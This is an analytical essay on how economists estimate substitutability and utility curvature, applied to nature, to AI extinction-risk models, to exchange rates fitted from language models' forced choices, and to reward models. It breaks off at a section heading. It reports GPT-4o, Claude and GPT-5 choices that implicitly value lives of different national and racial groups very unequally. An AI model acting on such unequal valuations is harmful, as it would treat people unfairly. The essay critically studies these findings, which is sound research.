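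If the CES function held even with no nature left, Drupp and colleagues' estimate would imply that people would accept the end of all flood protection, breathable air and wildlife in exchange for a pay rise of about a third. They don't draw this conclusion, and the surveys don't support it, because respondents weren't asked to value losses anywhere near that large.

The interval of 21 to 47 percent also leaves out the uncertainty about k. With the income elasticity held at 1/1.70 and today's price unchanged, the compensation for losing everything is 11 percent if k is 0, 29 percent if k equals the income elasticity, and 150 percent if k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, no amount is enough. All of these functions fit the income data equally well, so more surveys of the same kind wouldn't rule any of them out.

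Drupp and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that most of the surveys concern small, local projects, while the estimate assumes that the preferences they reveal also hold for the whole world. Someone asked about one wetland can usually visit another, or rely on another to absorb floods, but that isn't possible once all wetlands are gone. This suggests σ is lower for nature as a whole than for any single site, although Drupp and colleagues note that the difference could go either way. They also mention an argument that survey respondents anchor on suggested amounts, which would make the estimated income elasticity too low and σ too high.

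### Why some economists assume a low σ

Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, use food to argue that substitutability is limited. They put agriculture at 24 percent of world output, several times its actual share, but the argument works with any share. At 24 percent, losing one percent of agriculture might cost 0.24 percent of world output. Losing half of it would cost far more than 12 percent, because food prices would soar until spending on food crowded out everything else. Agriculture's share is small today because food is plentiful, so that share is not a limit on what people could lose.

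Sterner and Persson then apply this to climate policy using DICE, a model used to find the emissions path with the highest total welfare. They give environmental goods a weight of 10 percent, set σ to 0.5, and double the model's estimate of climate damage to include harm to those goods. When they treat this harm as a loss of ordinary consumption, carbon dioxide on the best path exceeds 600 parts per million by 2100 and warming eventually passes 3.5°C. When they treat it as a loss of environmental goods, carbon dioxide reaches about 450 parts per million and warming only slightly exceeds 2°C. Both runs discount the future heavily. Much of the debate at the time was about the discount rate, and they show that σ can matter about as much.

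They assumed a σ of 0.5 and say that a good estimate is hard to get. When they raise σ to 1, the effect of rising relative prices almost disappears, because DICE measures damage as a percentage of output. The cost of a given harm therefore already rises in proportion to consumption, which is also what σ = 1 implies. By the same reasoning, a σ of 1.70 would make future harm to nature count for less than it does in the version without relative prices. If the step from income to nature is sound, the survey estimate reverses the direction of the adjustment they used to argue for stricter climate policy.

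Sterner and Persson's best reply is that nature includes many services, some much easier to replace than others, and that those with a low σ come to dominate the total. Suppose two services are each worth 5 percent of market consumption today, one with σ = 2 and the other with σ = 0.5, and that the price of each follows the CES formula. If C/E rises 17-fold over a century, the first will be worth 1.2 percent of consumption and the second 85 percent. An analyst who used the average σ of 1.25 for both would predict a combined value of less than 6 percent.

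Drupp and colleagues pool all services to estimate one elasticity for general use. When they split the sample by type of service, the elasticities range only from 0.43 to 0.87, which is some evidence against very large differences between types. But many surveys cover several services at once, which makes such differences harder to detect, and few people have ever had to pay for pollination or a stable climate.

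### Trees or euros

Drupp also led an experiment that estimates σ without using income differences. In *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences*, Drupp, Meya and colleagues (2024) gave more than 2,000 Germans 30 choices each. In each choice, participants divided a budget between money and planting forest trees, and the price of trees relative to money varied from 0.3 to 3. A person's σ can be inferred from how much their mix changes with the price.

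Among the 1,428 people whose choices were consistent enough to analyse, the median σ was about 0.4, and more than three quarters had a σ below 1. The results were similar whether the choices were real or hypothetical. A σ below 1 means that nature is essential, whereas the survey estimate was above 1. A separate analysis of 36 German surveys found an income elasticity of about 3, which implies a σ of about 0.3, so Germans may simply find nature harder to replace than most people do.

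The experiment avoids the step from income to nature, but its stakes were small. All the real donations together paid for 338 trees. If participants had thought of the money as an addition to their yearly income and of the trees as an addition to Germany's forests, no choice would have noticeably changed their mix of consumption and nature. Even a person with a σ of 0.4 should then have put the whole budget into whichever option was worth more at the going price. Most participants split it, so they were probably treating the budget as a separate prize to share between themselves and a good cause. The estimated σ would then describe how people like to share a small prize, and the same person could have a quite different σ for total consumption and total forest.

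The experiment also couldn't estimate σ for 110 people who gave almost everything to one side at every price. *Heterogeneous Substitutability Preferences* suggests that many of them might respond to more extreme prices, and proposes repeating the experiment in other countries and with other environmental goods. Repeating it would test whether the low σ is specific to Germans or to trees, but the amounts at stake would still be tiny compared with the forests people already have.

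## Survival against consumption

Economists who put a price on survival also have to work from small stakes, because their data come from people who accept tiny risks of death for modest sums. But some economists now use the resulting price to judge risks of human extinction.

### A price inferred from small risks

Suppose a construction job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year, and workers will take it for an extra $1,000 a year. Ten thousand workers together receive an extra $10 million a year, and the added risk kills one of them a year on average. Economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life. It is a marginal rate of substitution (MRS) between survival and money, not a sum for which anyone would agree to die.

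Jones converts this figure into the value of a year of life in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, journal version 2024). For a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

### How long to run the AI

Jones imagines a planner who chooses how many years, if any, to run an advanced AI. In each year of use, consumption per person grows by 10 percent and there is a 1 percent risk that the AI kills everyone. Both growth and risk stop when the planner turns it off. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at the start, and that survivors then consume the same amount forever.

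Let g be the growth rate, h the yearly risk and T the number of years of use, with today's consumption set to 1. The planner chooses T to maximize

e^(−hT) · u(c), where c = e^(gT).

The first factor is the chance of survival, u(c) is the utility of a year at consumption c, and death has a utility of zero. Population and the discount rate multiply everything by a constant, so they don't affect the choice.

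Running the AI slightly longer costs h · u(c) per year of use and gains g · c · u′(c), where u′ is marginal utility. The planner should therefore continue as long as

h · v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c)/(c · u′(c)).

Here v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is 6 today. With g at 10 percent and h at 1 percent, the planner should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

How much richer people must be before that happens depends on curvature. Jones uses a utility function with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

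u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Its marginal utility is c^(−γ), so each one percent rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ percent. The constant ū has no effect on choices between levels of consumption, even risky ones, but it determines how much better life is than death. For γ other than 1,

v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).

Setting v(1) to 6 gives ū = 6 + 1/(γ−1), which is 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. In the logarithmic case, ū is 6. Every γ then gives the same value of life at today's consumption.

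| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts a one in three chance of extinction to make survivors 55 times richer. With γ = 2, the planner stops after less than five years.

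The reason is how quickly the value of life rises with consumption. In the logarithmic case, log c has to rise by 4 for v(c) to go from 6 to 10. With γ = 2, v(c) rises in proportion to consumption, apart from a constant, so a 57 percent increase in consumption is enough to reach 10. Utility also has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ = 2, it is 6 today and cannot exceed 7, so even unlimited consumption would not justify a risk of more than one in seven.

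If γ is really 2 and the planner acts as if it were 1 (logarithmic utility), expected welfare falls by 22 percent compared with never using the AI. If γ is really 1 and the planner acts as if it were 2, expected welfare rises by 3 percent instead of the 12 percent available.

The effect of γ reverses when people have to give up consumption. To remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, people would give up 5.8 percent of their consumption permanently if γ is 1 and 5.5 percent if it is 3. To remove a one in three risk, they would give up 86 percent if γ is 1 but only 55 percent if it is 3, because high curvature makes poverty more painful. A high γ is therefore the cautious assumption when the AI would make people much richer, but not when safety requires them to give up much of their consumption.

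For a 1 percent risk, γ makes little difference, which supports a simpler calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025). At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual output per person. Jones also builds a model in which spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

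### The first year of use

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner shouldn't turn on the AI, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. At today's consumption, a 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption (2 percent times 6), and growth adds only 10 percent. A 1 percent risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent, so turning on the AI is worthwhile. This comparison uses only the value of life today, which is the same for every γ. As with the household's purchases of food, the planner needs to know the curvature only to decide how far to move, because the local tradeoff rate determines whether to move at all.

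This works because v(c) rises with consumption when γ is 1 or more, so a planner who loses by starting would lose even more by continuing. It can fail when γ is low. With γ = 0.6, v(c) falls from 6 towards 2.5 as people get richer. At a yearly risk of 2 percent, expected welfare falls for about eight years, but it exceeds today's level after about 17 and keeps rising. By this calculation the planner should never turn off the AI, even though extinction becomes almost certain.

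The first step can also depend on curvature if the economy would grow without AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds 2 percent growth without AI to Jones's model and spreads the risk over time. In the case closest to logarithmic utility, the best length of time to use the AI falls from 37 years to 15, and in another case the planner no longer uses it.

A planner who knew today's value of life exactly would still need to know γ before deciding whether to start. As a rough calculation, suppose the planner discounts the future at 2 percent a year, and a first year of AI raises consumption in every later year by 8 percent relative to ordinary growth but carries a 1 percent risk of losing the whole future. With γ = 1, the gain is worth 4.0 years of today's consumption, more than the expected loss of 3.5. With γ = 2, the gain is worth only 2.0, because extra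 consumption matters less to people who will be richer anyway, and the expected loss of 3.3 exceeds it.

Houlden also considers a six-month pause for safety research before the AI runs. If the pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, it raises welfare when curvature is low and lowers it when curvature is high. With high curvature, the planner uses the AI only briefly, so there is less risk for the pause to reduce.

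Both models take the yearly risk of using the AI as given. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let it depend on policy. Faster technological progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. They therefore argue that speeding up all technology usually lowers the total risk of a catastrophe, unless policy is extremely bad or the acceleration itself is dangerous. The rising value of life, which is the reason to stop in Jones's model, is a reason for optimism about growth in theirs.

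### When the constant isn't reset

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what one-off risk of extinction a planner would accept in return for annual growth of 30 percent instead of 1.75 percent. They use CRRA utility and set its constant by measuring consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, where utility is zero, rather than by fitting it to the value of a statistical life.

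Their published results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times this minimum. We can use that figure to calculate the value they implicitly place on a year of life, and what their planner would accept if that value were 6, as in Jones's model. The table uses their discount rate of 3 percent.

| γ | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Risk accepted | Risk accepted if the value is 6 |
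|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a γ above 1 and take 1.5 as their baseline. At that value, their function implies a value of around $17 million for a year of an average American's life, which no evidence on wages and risk supports. Most of the difference between accepted risks of 45 percent and 0.28 percent comes from this change in the local tradeoff rate, not from curvature. With the constant reset, the accepted risk still falls steeply as γ rises, but it stays far above 0.28 percent.

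Their argument for spending more on AI safety is less sensitive to the constant. With γ = 1, they find that society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of its consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Resetting the constant lowers this to about 80 percent.

### What people's choices say about γ

Economists call γ the elasticity of marginal utility and estimate it from several kinds of behaviour. *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* explains that the standard approach uses one value of γ for all of them. This assumes that people dislike differences in consumption equally, whether between people, between years or between lucky and unlucky outcomes.

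Most estimates of curvature come from saving decisions. When interest rates rise, people get more future consumption for each unit they give up now. If their marginal utility falls quickly as consumption rises, they prefer steady consumption and respond little. Under CRRA utility, a one-point rise in the interest rate raises planned consumption growth by 1/γ points. Havranek (2013) examined 2,735 estimates of this response from 169 studies and found that researchers report negative and insignificant results less often than they should. After correcting for this, the average response among people who own financial assets is 0.3 to 0.4, so γ is about 2.5 to 3.3. In data on whole economies the corrected average is zero, which would put no upper limit on γ.

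Economists can also infer γ from income tax, if they assume that legislators want everyone to sacrifice the same amount of utility. Under CRRA utility, this requires

1 − marginal tax rate = (1 − average tax rate)^γ.

An average tax rate of 25 percent and a marginal rate of 35 percent then imply a γ of 1.5. The method covers very high incomes, but it measures legislators' judgment about rich people, mixed with their worries about work incentives and votes.

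Another method infers curvature from the insurance people buy at prices above the expected payout. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) shows that risk aversion doesn't have to match the fall in marginal utility, even in the standard theory of choice under risk, because it also depends on a person's attitude to risk itself. Someone may buy a lot of insurance because they dislike gambling, not because their marginal utility falls quickly.

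Researchers can ask the same people all these questions in a survey. Kimball, Reck and colleagues (2024), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited*, used hypothetical choices about risk, timing, altruism and inequality, and corrected for errors in the answers. The median curvature ranged from 0.6 to 13.2 depending on the kind of question, and was highest for altruism, followed by risk. These estimates vary more across kinds of question than γ does across Jones's table.

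Pooled British and American estimates, most of them based on saving, average about 1.6, but pooling assumes that the different methods measure the same thing. In *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals*, which discusses how to weight benefits to rich and poor people, Hammitt (2026) says that every available method requires strong assumptions, which users don't always recognize, and concludes that analysts have to choose the weights by judgment.

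### The value of life at higher incomes

The decision Jones's planner faces depends on how the value of life changes with consumption, and γ is a way to predict that change. Studies of how the value of a statistical life varies with income therefore provide the most direct evidence. The planner doesn't strictly need to know how people save or insure.

A year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money. When consumption rises by one percent, this rises by

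γ + 1/v(c) percent.

At v = 6, the income elasticity of the value of life should be about 1.2 if γ is 1, and 2.2 if γ is 2. *Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which combines surveys from many countries, estimates the elasticity at about 0.55 in richer countries and 1.0 in poorer ones, and reports that wage studies give similar figures. An elasticity of 0.55 implies a γ of about 0.4, far below the estimates from saving.

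| Evidence | γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of life in richer countries | 0.4 | never stops | approaches 100% |
| Lowest survey median | 0.6 | never stops | approaches 100% |
| Pooled estimates | 1.6 | 7 | 7% |
| Saving by asset owners | 2.5 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 2.1 | 3% to 2% |
| Highest survey median | 13.2 | 0.4 | 0.4% |

This evidence is too weak to conclude that the AI should run forever. With a constant γ of 0.4, the elasticity would be lower in poor countries than in rich ones, but the surveys find the opposite, which is evidence against CRRA utility over such a wide range of incomes. Comparisons between countries have the same weakness as comparisons between taxpayers, because people with different incomes may have different attitudes to danger. Respondents may also give unreliable answers about very small risks. Still, anyone who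 uses a γ of 2 in this model should explain why the value of life appears to rise so much more slowly with income than the model predicts.

The evidence also covers a limited range of incomes. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) reports that wage studies of the value of life hardly exist outside higher-income countries. At the high end, the planner with logarithmic utility stops when the average person consumes about $2.2 million a year, and no study has measured what a whole society that rich would pay for safety.

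The planner with γ = 2 stops at consumption of about $63,000, a level many people already reach. At that level, a year of life is worth about $630,000 if γ is 2 and about $405,000 if γ is 1, so better studies of people at ordinary American incomes could distinguish the two cases. If the value of life rose as fast as γ = 2 implies, the planner would stop within the observed range. If it rose slowly, the planner would continue into a range with no data, and the best stopping point would depend on the shape of the value function there.

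### Longer lives instead of more consumption

Jones makes an important exception for an AI that also reduces ordinary deaths. In a second version of the model, the planner decides once whether to adopt the AI, and everyone faces the whole extinction risk immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

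| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters much more than making consumption infinite. The planner discounts the future at 1 percent plus the death rate, so cutting the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent lowers the discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. Regardless of γ, this raises the value of the future by a third, which is enough to justify a 25 percent risk of extinction with no gain in consumption.

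The effect grows if the planner cares more about the future. Lowering the first part of the discount rate from 1 percent to −0.45 percent makes the total fall from 0.55 to 0.05 percent when the death rate halves. The value of the future then rises elevenfold, and the acceptable risk exceeds 90 percent for all three values of γ. (The first part can be negative because Jones subtracts the birth rate from it.)

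Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are measured in the same units, so diminishing marginal utility of consumption doesn't affect the tradeoff between them. But this requires treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. The model also treats years of life the way a weighted sum treats goods, with zero curvature, so twice as many years are twice as valuable however many there already are.

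*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year and varies the curvature of the value placed on population. The acceptable risk is 52 percent if value is proportional to population, 36 percent if it rises with the logarithm of population, and 8 percent under a CRRA function of population.

The 36 percent figure is too high because harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero. Adding a constant to the utility function changes the acceptable risk when extinction has a fixed value of zero, which is why Jones had to reset ū, but harsimony assumes it makes no difference and uses 1 to simplify the algebra. With eight billion people, the logarithm is about 23, and slightly faster population growth adds little to it, so the acceptable risk would be much lower.

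Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that a successful superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) would extend this to about 1,400 years by stopping ageing. Launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 years is about 40 years.

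Bostrom recognizes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Other versions of the model therefore apply a CRRA function to quality-adjusted years of life, with a γ of 0.26, a value he describes as typical of health economics. This makes longer delays for safety work worthwhile.

The comparison between 40 and 1,400 years changes much less. With γ = 0.26, a person would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and double their lifespan, because they would accept at most a 40 percent risk of death for that gain, but they would accept a risk of up to 93 percent to live 1,400 years instead of 40. If γ were 0.8, the highest risk they would accept for 1,400 years would be 51 percent. If no lifespan could be worth more than twice as much as 40 years, it would be 50 percent. Choices about treatments that add a few years or decades can't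 show which of these functions is right at 1,400 years.

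## Exchange rates computed from language models' choices

Evidence on the value of survival covers only small risks because researchers can't offer people large ones. But they can ask a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) thousands of hypothetical questions about any quantities they like. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such questions to calculate how many lives or years of life of one kind a model treats as equal to one of another kind. Their most extreme result still comes from extending a curve far beyond the quantities they asked about.

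### From forced choices to curves

Each question describes two observations about the world, asks which implied state of the world the model prefers, and allows only the answers "A" and "B". To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues use options of the form "N units of X", where X can be people from a certain country saved from terminal illness, or quality-adjusted life years (roughly, years in full health) for a named person. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because an indifferent model often picks the same letter whichever option it stands for.

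They then fit a random-utility model, in which the utility of each option o varies from answer to answer around a mean μ(o) with variance σ²(o). If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y))/√(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The fitting software finds the means and variances that best match the observed answers. It doesn't need answers for every pair, and it selects pairs whose estimated utilities are close, since those are the most informative.

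The choices are far from random. Utilities fitted to choices among 500 varied outcomes by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, predicted 92 percent of its choices on pairs left out of the fit, compared with about 50 percent for random answers.

The last step is to fit a curve to the mean utilities of each good:

U(N) = a · ln N + b.

Here b is the utility of a single unit, and the slope a measures how much utility rises as the quantity grows. The logarithm is the CRRA function with γ = 1, so the method lets goods differ in a and b but assumes γ = 1 for all of them.

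### Quantities of equal worth

To find how many units of Y are worth N units of X, set the two utilities equal:

a_Y · ln M + b_Y = a_X · ln N + b_X.

Solving for M gives

M = N^(a_X/a_Y) · e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y).

The exchange rate is M/N. If the slopes are equal, the power of N is 1 and the rate is the same for every N. Otherwise the rate depends on N, the quantity of X chosen as reference. Suppose single units of X and Y have the same utility, but the slope is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y. Then M = N², so ten units of X are worth 100 units of Y, and a tenth of a unit of X is worth a hundredth of a unit of Y. An analyst could therefore report that X is worth ten times as much as Y by choosing N = 10, or a tenth as much by choosing N = 0.1.

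The exchange rate also depends on which good the calculation starts from. Suppose a unit of X has a utility 5 higher than a unit of Y, and the slopes are 0.5 for X and 0.1 for Y. One unit of X is then worth e^50 units of Y, or about 5 × 10²¹. If the calculation starts from one unit of Y instead, the matching quantity of X is e^(−10) units, which implies a rate of about 22,000 units of Y per unit of X.

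Mazeika and colleagues combine "forward and backward comparisons" so that the rate from X to Y is the reciprocal of the rate from Y to X, but they don't give the formula. A geometric mean would make the rates reciprocal, and in the example it would give about 10¹³, a rate that neither calculation produced.

### A rate beyond the chart

The first version of *Utility Engineering* includes a chart of how GPT-4o values the wellbeing of particular people, with the number 6.4 × 10²¹ printed on it. Mazeika and colleagues don't say whose bar the number belongs to. The bars seem to be ordered from the most valued person, Malala Yousafzai, to the least valued, Vladimir Putin. The axis covers only 0.00001 to 1,000, so the number probably labels a bar at one end that runs off the chart.

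The paper writes the quantities only as N₁, N₂ and so on, but its plot of the fitted wellbeing curves extends from about 0.1 to 10 life years, so the largest ratio between two quantities in that range is about 100 to one. A rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ far exceeds that ratio, whichever bar it belongs to. Eight billion people living 80 years each would have a total of 6.4 × 10¹¹ life years, one ten-billionth of that number.

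An exchange rate of 6.4 × 10²¹ can arise without an extreme preference. It is about e^50.2, so a utility gap of 4 and a slope of 0.08 are enough to produce it. The utilities in the plot lie between about −2 and 2, so a gap of 4 is about the largest possible there. With a slope of 0.08, going from 0.1 to 10 life years raises utility by only 0.37. If the bar is Putin's, the simplest reading is that GPT-4o's answers hardly depended on how many good years he got.

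A later version of the chart, in the paper published at NeurIPS, keeps the same axis but omits the number. Any rate above 100 or below 0.01 on that axis still relies on quantities outside the plotted range.

### What a good fit shows

Critics object that the step from fitted curves to real tradeoffs is too large. Mazeika, the paper's first author, replies that the logarithmic curves fit very well and that the analysis leaves out the cases where they don't. The analysis drops any person or group for which the mean squared error of the fit exceeds 0.05.

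This cutoff is a useful check on steep curves but a weak one on flat curves, which produce the largest exchange rates. If the true slope is 0.1 and the quantities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, even a horizontal line would have an error of only about 0.02 and pass. On a horizontal line, extra units add no utility, so no quantity of that good could make up for a utility gap.

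The choice of a logarithm also matters. The table compares three CRRA curves for good Y, with γ of 0.9, 1 (the logarithm) and 1.1, all with a slope of 0.1 at one unit. Between 0.1 and 10 units, the curves with γ of 0.9 and 1.1 differ from the logarithm by less than 0.03 in utility. The last three columns give the quantity of Y worth one unit of X, for different gaps between the utility of one unit of X and that of one unit of Y.

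| Utility of N units of Y, relative to one unit | At 10 units | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.1 − 1 | 0.26 | 6.2 | 1,024 | 60 million |
| 0.1 · ln N | 0.23 | 7.4 | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1 − N^(−0.1) | 0.21 | 9.3 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

With a gap of 0.2, the computed amount lies inside the range and the curves roughly agree, but with a gap of 5 they give 60 million, 5 × 10²¹ or no amount at all. Twenty answers per pair could hardly distinguish the curves, because the share of "A" answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points when the model is close to indifferent. Pooling many pairs would help only inside the range.

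Inside the range, estimating an exchange rate may not require a curve. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o chooses a car over $1,000 and $10,000 over a car, whichever order the options come in. With $3,000, it picks "A" in both orders, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. For these questions, a car is worth somewhere between $1,000 and $10,000. This holds under any relabelling of utility that preserves the order of the options.

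In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported as their headline result that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Prompts built with their released code include 1, 500 and 600 people, so this rate can be checked without extrapolation.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) further supports estimating preferences from such choices. The researchers trained an open model to each of two known levels of risk aversion and recovered both from its choices on menus it hadn't seen in training. But they had chosen the utility function themselves, and nobody knows the right one for GPT-4o's answers about lives.

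### What the model thinks it is choosing

The dispute over the 10-to-one result is mainly about the wording of the question. The model is asked which state of the world it prefers, given an observation, and isn't told that choosing one group means the other group dies. Critics argue that a model may therefore be comparing two pieces of news. In their example, hearing that someone in Nigeria has been saved from malaria is good news, but hearing the same about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria has become more common there. A model could prefer the Nigerian news without valuing American lives less.

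One critic reran the experiment with the released code and then reworded the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die.

| GPT-4o's exchange rate | Published | Rerun, original wording | Rerun, both outcomes stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | about 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | about 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order in these comparisons, but most of the difference in size disappeared. The first author replied that the questions are deliberately about states of the world relative to an assumed baseline, and that questions stating both outcomes describe different states, so the utilities needn't match. He also said that the rates stayed much the same when "who would otherwise die" was added to the original wording to rule out effects of different countries' health care. The paper lists the lack of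 a shared baseline as a limitation.

This is a reasonable defence of the utilities as a description of answers to one kind of question, but a weaker defence of the claim that GPT-4o would trade 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, because most readers would take that to mean that one group lives and the other dies.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested seven languages, several phrasings, different labels for the options, and long software-engineering logs placed before the question. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals, which is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable. But exchange rates can change a lot with little effect on that correlation. On curves with a slope of 0.5, a shift of only about 0.65 in the utility gap lowers a rate from 6.2 to 1.7, and the utilities in these tests range from about −3 to 3.

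Other contexts can change even the ranking. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that models' preferences between countries shift with the deployment setting. The software logs may have had little effect because they were unrelated to the questions that followed.

### From answers to actions

Forced choices between "A" and "B" don't test whether a model said to trade lives at 10 to one would use that ratio when advising an army or comparing charities, as someone who hears the figure might expect. Critics point out that researchers could test this by putting models in simulated versions of those situations.

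Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence beyond forced choices. They asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. This links the fitted utilities to freely written answers, though the questions were still hypothetical.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) later tested whether models do better work when it is linked to outcomes with high rather than low fitted utilities. Judges compared the work without knowing which outcomes it was linked to. Across 8,400 comparisons, the main result was null. The outcomes differed in utility by 2.18 on average, so similarity between them is unlikely to explain the null result. The models may not work harder for outcomes they prefer, which would leave open how they would choose between those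 outcomes in a real decision.

### Newer models, and answers after reasoning

A replication used a similar method on models newer than GPT-4o, released in 2025, and still found large differences between groups in some of them. The choices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave most racial groups almost equal weight, but gave white people about a twentieth of the weight of the others. xAI's Grok 4 Fast gave roughly equal weight to people of different races and sexes.

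Some of the differences seem to reflect the wording more than the people described. Claude Haiku 4.5 placed "undocumented immigrants" at the top of one list and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, though both terms describe the same group. It also valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as US immigration officers. That number is hard to take literally without knowing whether the model ever had to choose between one person and thousands.

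The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers newer systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. It uses thousands of forced choices to rank people, companies and countries. Such a ranking doesn't require fitting a curve over quantities, so it avoids the extrapolation problem, but it doesn't show how much of one thing a model would give up for another.

Letting a model reason before it answers may affect the exchange rates more than which model is used. During the dispute, the paper's first author said that reasoning brought the rates much closer to one, and he compared answers given without and with reasoning to people's fast and slow thinking. He said the result would be added to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include it, so the size of the effect is unknown.

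If reasoning has a large effect, exchange rates from single-letter answers poorly predict what a model would do after reasoning about a decision over lives. They would be more relevant where developers turn reasoning off to save time or money. Reasoning might also change the slopes of the curves, in which case a rate near one at small quantities could still be far from one at large quantities.

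## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Developers of language models also fit value functions to choices between pairs, but here people choose between a model's answers. Developers then train the model to produce answers that the fitted function rates highly, and this optimization can lead to answers quite unlike the ones people compared.

### From comparisons to a score

A judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Both answers usually come from the current system, so its usual behaviour is the status quo. The goods are the qualities that make an answer better, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. Developers then train a reward model, which serves as the value function. It is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number called the reward.

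The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It has the same form as the rule for the household's erratic choices. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), a judge picks A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A judge therefore picks A 73 percent of the time if A's reward is higher by 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the data determine only the gaps between rewards.

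Judges sometimes can't decide between two answers, for example when one is much more accurate and the other much clearer. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that developers commonly discard such pairs, even though the pairs show where two goods conflict. Pairs of very different answers with nearly equal value are also the best evidence about curvature, so discarding them makes curvature even harder to estimate.

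### How far training moves the answers

Researchers measure the distance between the new system and the original one by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the new system gives it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers and researchers average the result over prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the new system gives only the best one percent of the original's answers, in unchanged proportions. Each of those answers is now 100 times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

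Shifting a bell curve by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2. The square root of the KL divergence, written d, is proportional to m, so it is a more natural measure of distance.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025). This bound is 0.6 nats for four answers and 5.9 for 1,000. OpenAI notes that best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization because the KL divergence grows slowly with n. To optimize further, developers use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the system itself to make high-reward answers more likely.

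### Curves that rise and then fall
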